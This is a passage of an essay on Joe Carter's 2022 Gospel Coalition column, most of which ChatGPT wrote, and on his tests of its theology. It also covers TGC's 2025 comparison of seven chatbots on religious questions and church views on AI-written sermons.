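In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the series covered the chatbot and what it might mean for ministry. Carter, again very probably the author, called it the best AI chatbot in history. He wrote that it had gained a million users in five days, while Facebook had taken ten months. He also wrote that it could be everywhere in his readers' online lives within a few months, which proved correct.

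The next two answers, on what ChatGPT was and why it mattered to churches, are bland and cheerful. They say AI would tailor digital evangelism to each person's interests and needs. Pastors could "target their sermons for maximum impact", churchgoers would get personalized advice and counselling, and churches would save time and money on volunteers, events and routine tasks. Carter then revealed that ChatGPT had written both answers. It had written 455 of the first 541 words, about 84 percent, and Carter only the opening.

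Even the most pastoral line in the passage, that AI "can never replace the human element of ministry", is ChatGPT's, though a reader could easily attribute it to Carter. Carter found the prose functional and "relatively informative" but without style, which he also said of his own writing. He called the ideas about ministry "sophomoric", meaning literally what an average second-year college student might put in an essay. He adapted Samuel Johnson's joke that a woman preaching is like a dog walking on its hind legs, which is not done well, but you are surprised to see it done at all.

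Carter thought ChatGPT might need "a few more years" to replace Christian journalists. He had put aside the worry about replacement in the Acton post, but now a machine had written most of his column. He also warned that it might soon be hard or impossible to tell whether one was dealing with a person or a bot online, as his own column had just shown.

He then gave ChatGPT three tests:

- Asked to explain Paul's letter to the Ephesians, it wrote about unity, humility, love and obedience. It left out salvation by grace through faith, which for most Protestants is the heart of the letter.
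- On Arminianism and Calvinism, it contrasted human freedom to choose God with God's sovereign choice of who will be saved. This is a passable summary for a beginner.
- For "explain the gospel", it wrote that God sent his Son to die on a cross, and that people who have faith in Jesus' death and resurrection receive forgiveness and eternal life.

Carter judged only the last answer, calling it "clear, succinct, biblical, and enthusiastic". He concluded that if ChatGPT could give answers like that, it might soon be an effective tool for ministry. This was far more hopeful than his comments a few paragraphs earlier on its ideas for churches. The two judgements are compatible, because a program can summarize a well-known doctrine correctly and still produce no new ideas for running a church.

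### A larger test in 2025

TGC tested chatbots more carefully in 2025. Mike Graham, programme director of its Keller Center, asked seven AI models seven religious questions that people often search for on Google, and seven theologians graded the answers against the basic Christianity of the Nicene Creed. The Chinese model DeepSeek came first by a wide margin and Perplexity second. Gemini, GPT and Claude, a group that included the model family that had impressed Carter, ranked in the middle with diplomatic answers that covered all sides. Grok and Meta's Llama did worst.

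The tests shared only one question, which was what the gospel is. In his other prompts, Carter also asked for an account of what Christians believe, which a chatbot can give without taking a position. Graham's list included "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" and "Does God exist?", which require a judgment about whether those beliefs are true. On the resurrection, DeepSeek wrote that many scholars think it highly probable, while Llama wrote that there was "limited empirical evidence to support or refute" it. Carter's prompts were easier, so his good result in 2022 does not contradict the mixed results in 2025.

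Graham's test had more models and more judges, but it was still small. It measured agreement with orthodox belief, which Graham called "theological accuracy", so an answer that overstated how many historians accept the resurrection could still have scored well. DeepSeek did badly only on whether God exists, and Graham's hunch was that Chinese censorship was the reason. He also found that answers improved a good deal when users told a chatbot their church tradition, which Carter had not done with ChatGPT.

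### After 2022

Carter had already covered AI twice by 2023, which was early by TGC's standards. Hansen recalled that the Keller Center decided that year that it needed a major focus on AI, and that at first nobody else wanted to talk about it. But no article by Carter from 2023 to 2026 on extinction risk, AI regulation, AI companions or AI in sermons has been found. His fullest views may be in the book he was writing on AI and the Christian faith.

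Carter may also have written *Christians Need Responsible Thinking on Artificial Intelligence*, which the magazine *Providence* has filed under his name. Its summary calls for "a big dose of realism" and describes most uses of AI as "immensely beneficial and non-threatening". These views would fit with the 2019 article, but magazines also tag articles with the names of people discussed in them, and this article's author and date are unknown.

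His colleagues and former employer have been more definite, particularly about preaching. Hansen has told pastors that AI will write their next sermon and that they should decide now what limits to set on its use. The ERLC, in its guide for churches, calls it broadly "unwise and unethical" to let AI replace the hard work of preparing a sermon, because studying the text is supposed to change the preacher. It allows AI as one aid among many, preferably after the pastor has done his own study. Carter, who preaches to the same kind of congregation, has not said in print whether he agrees.
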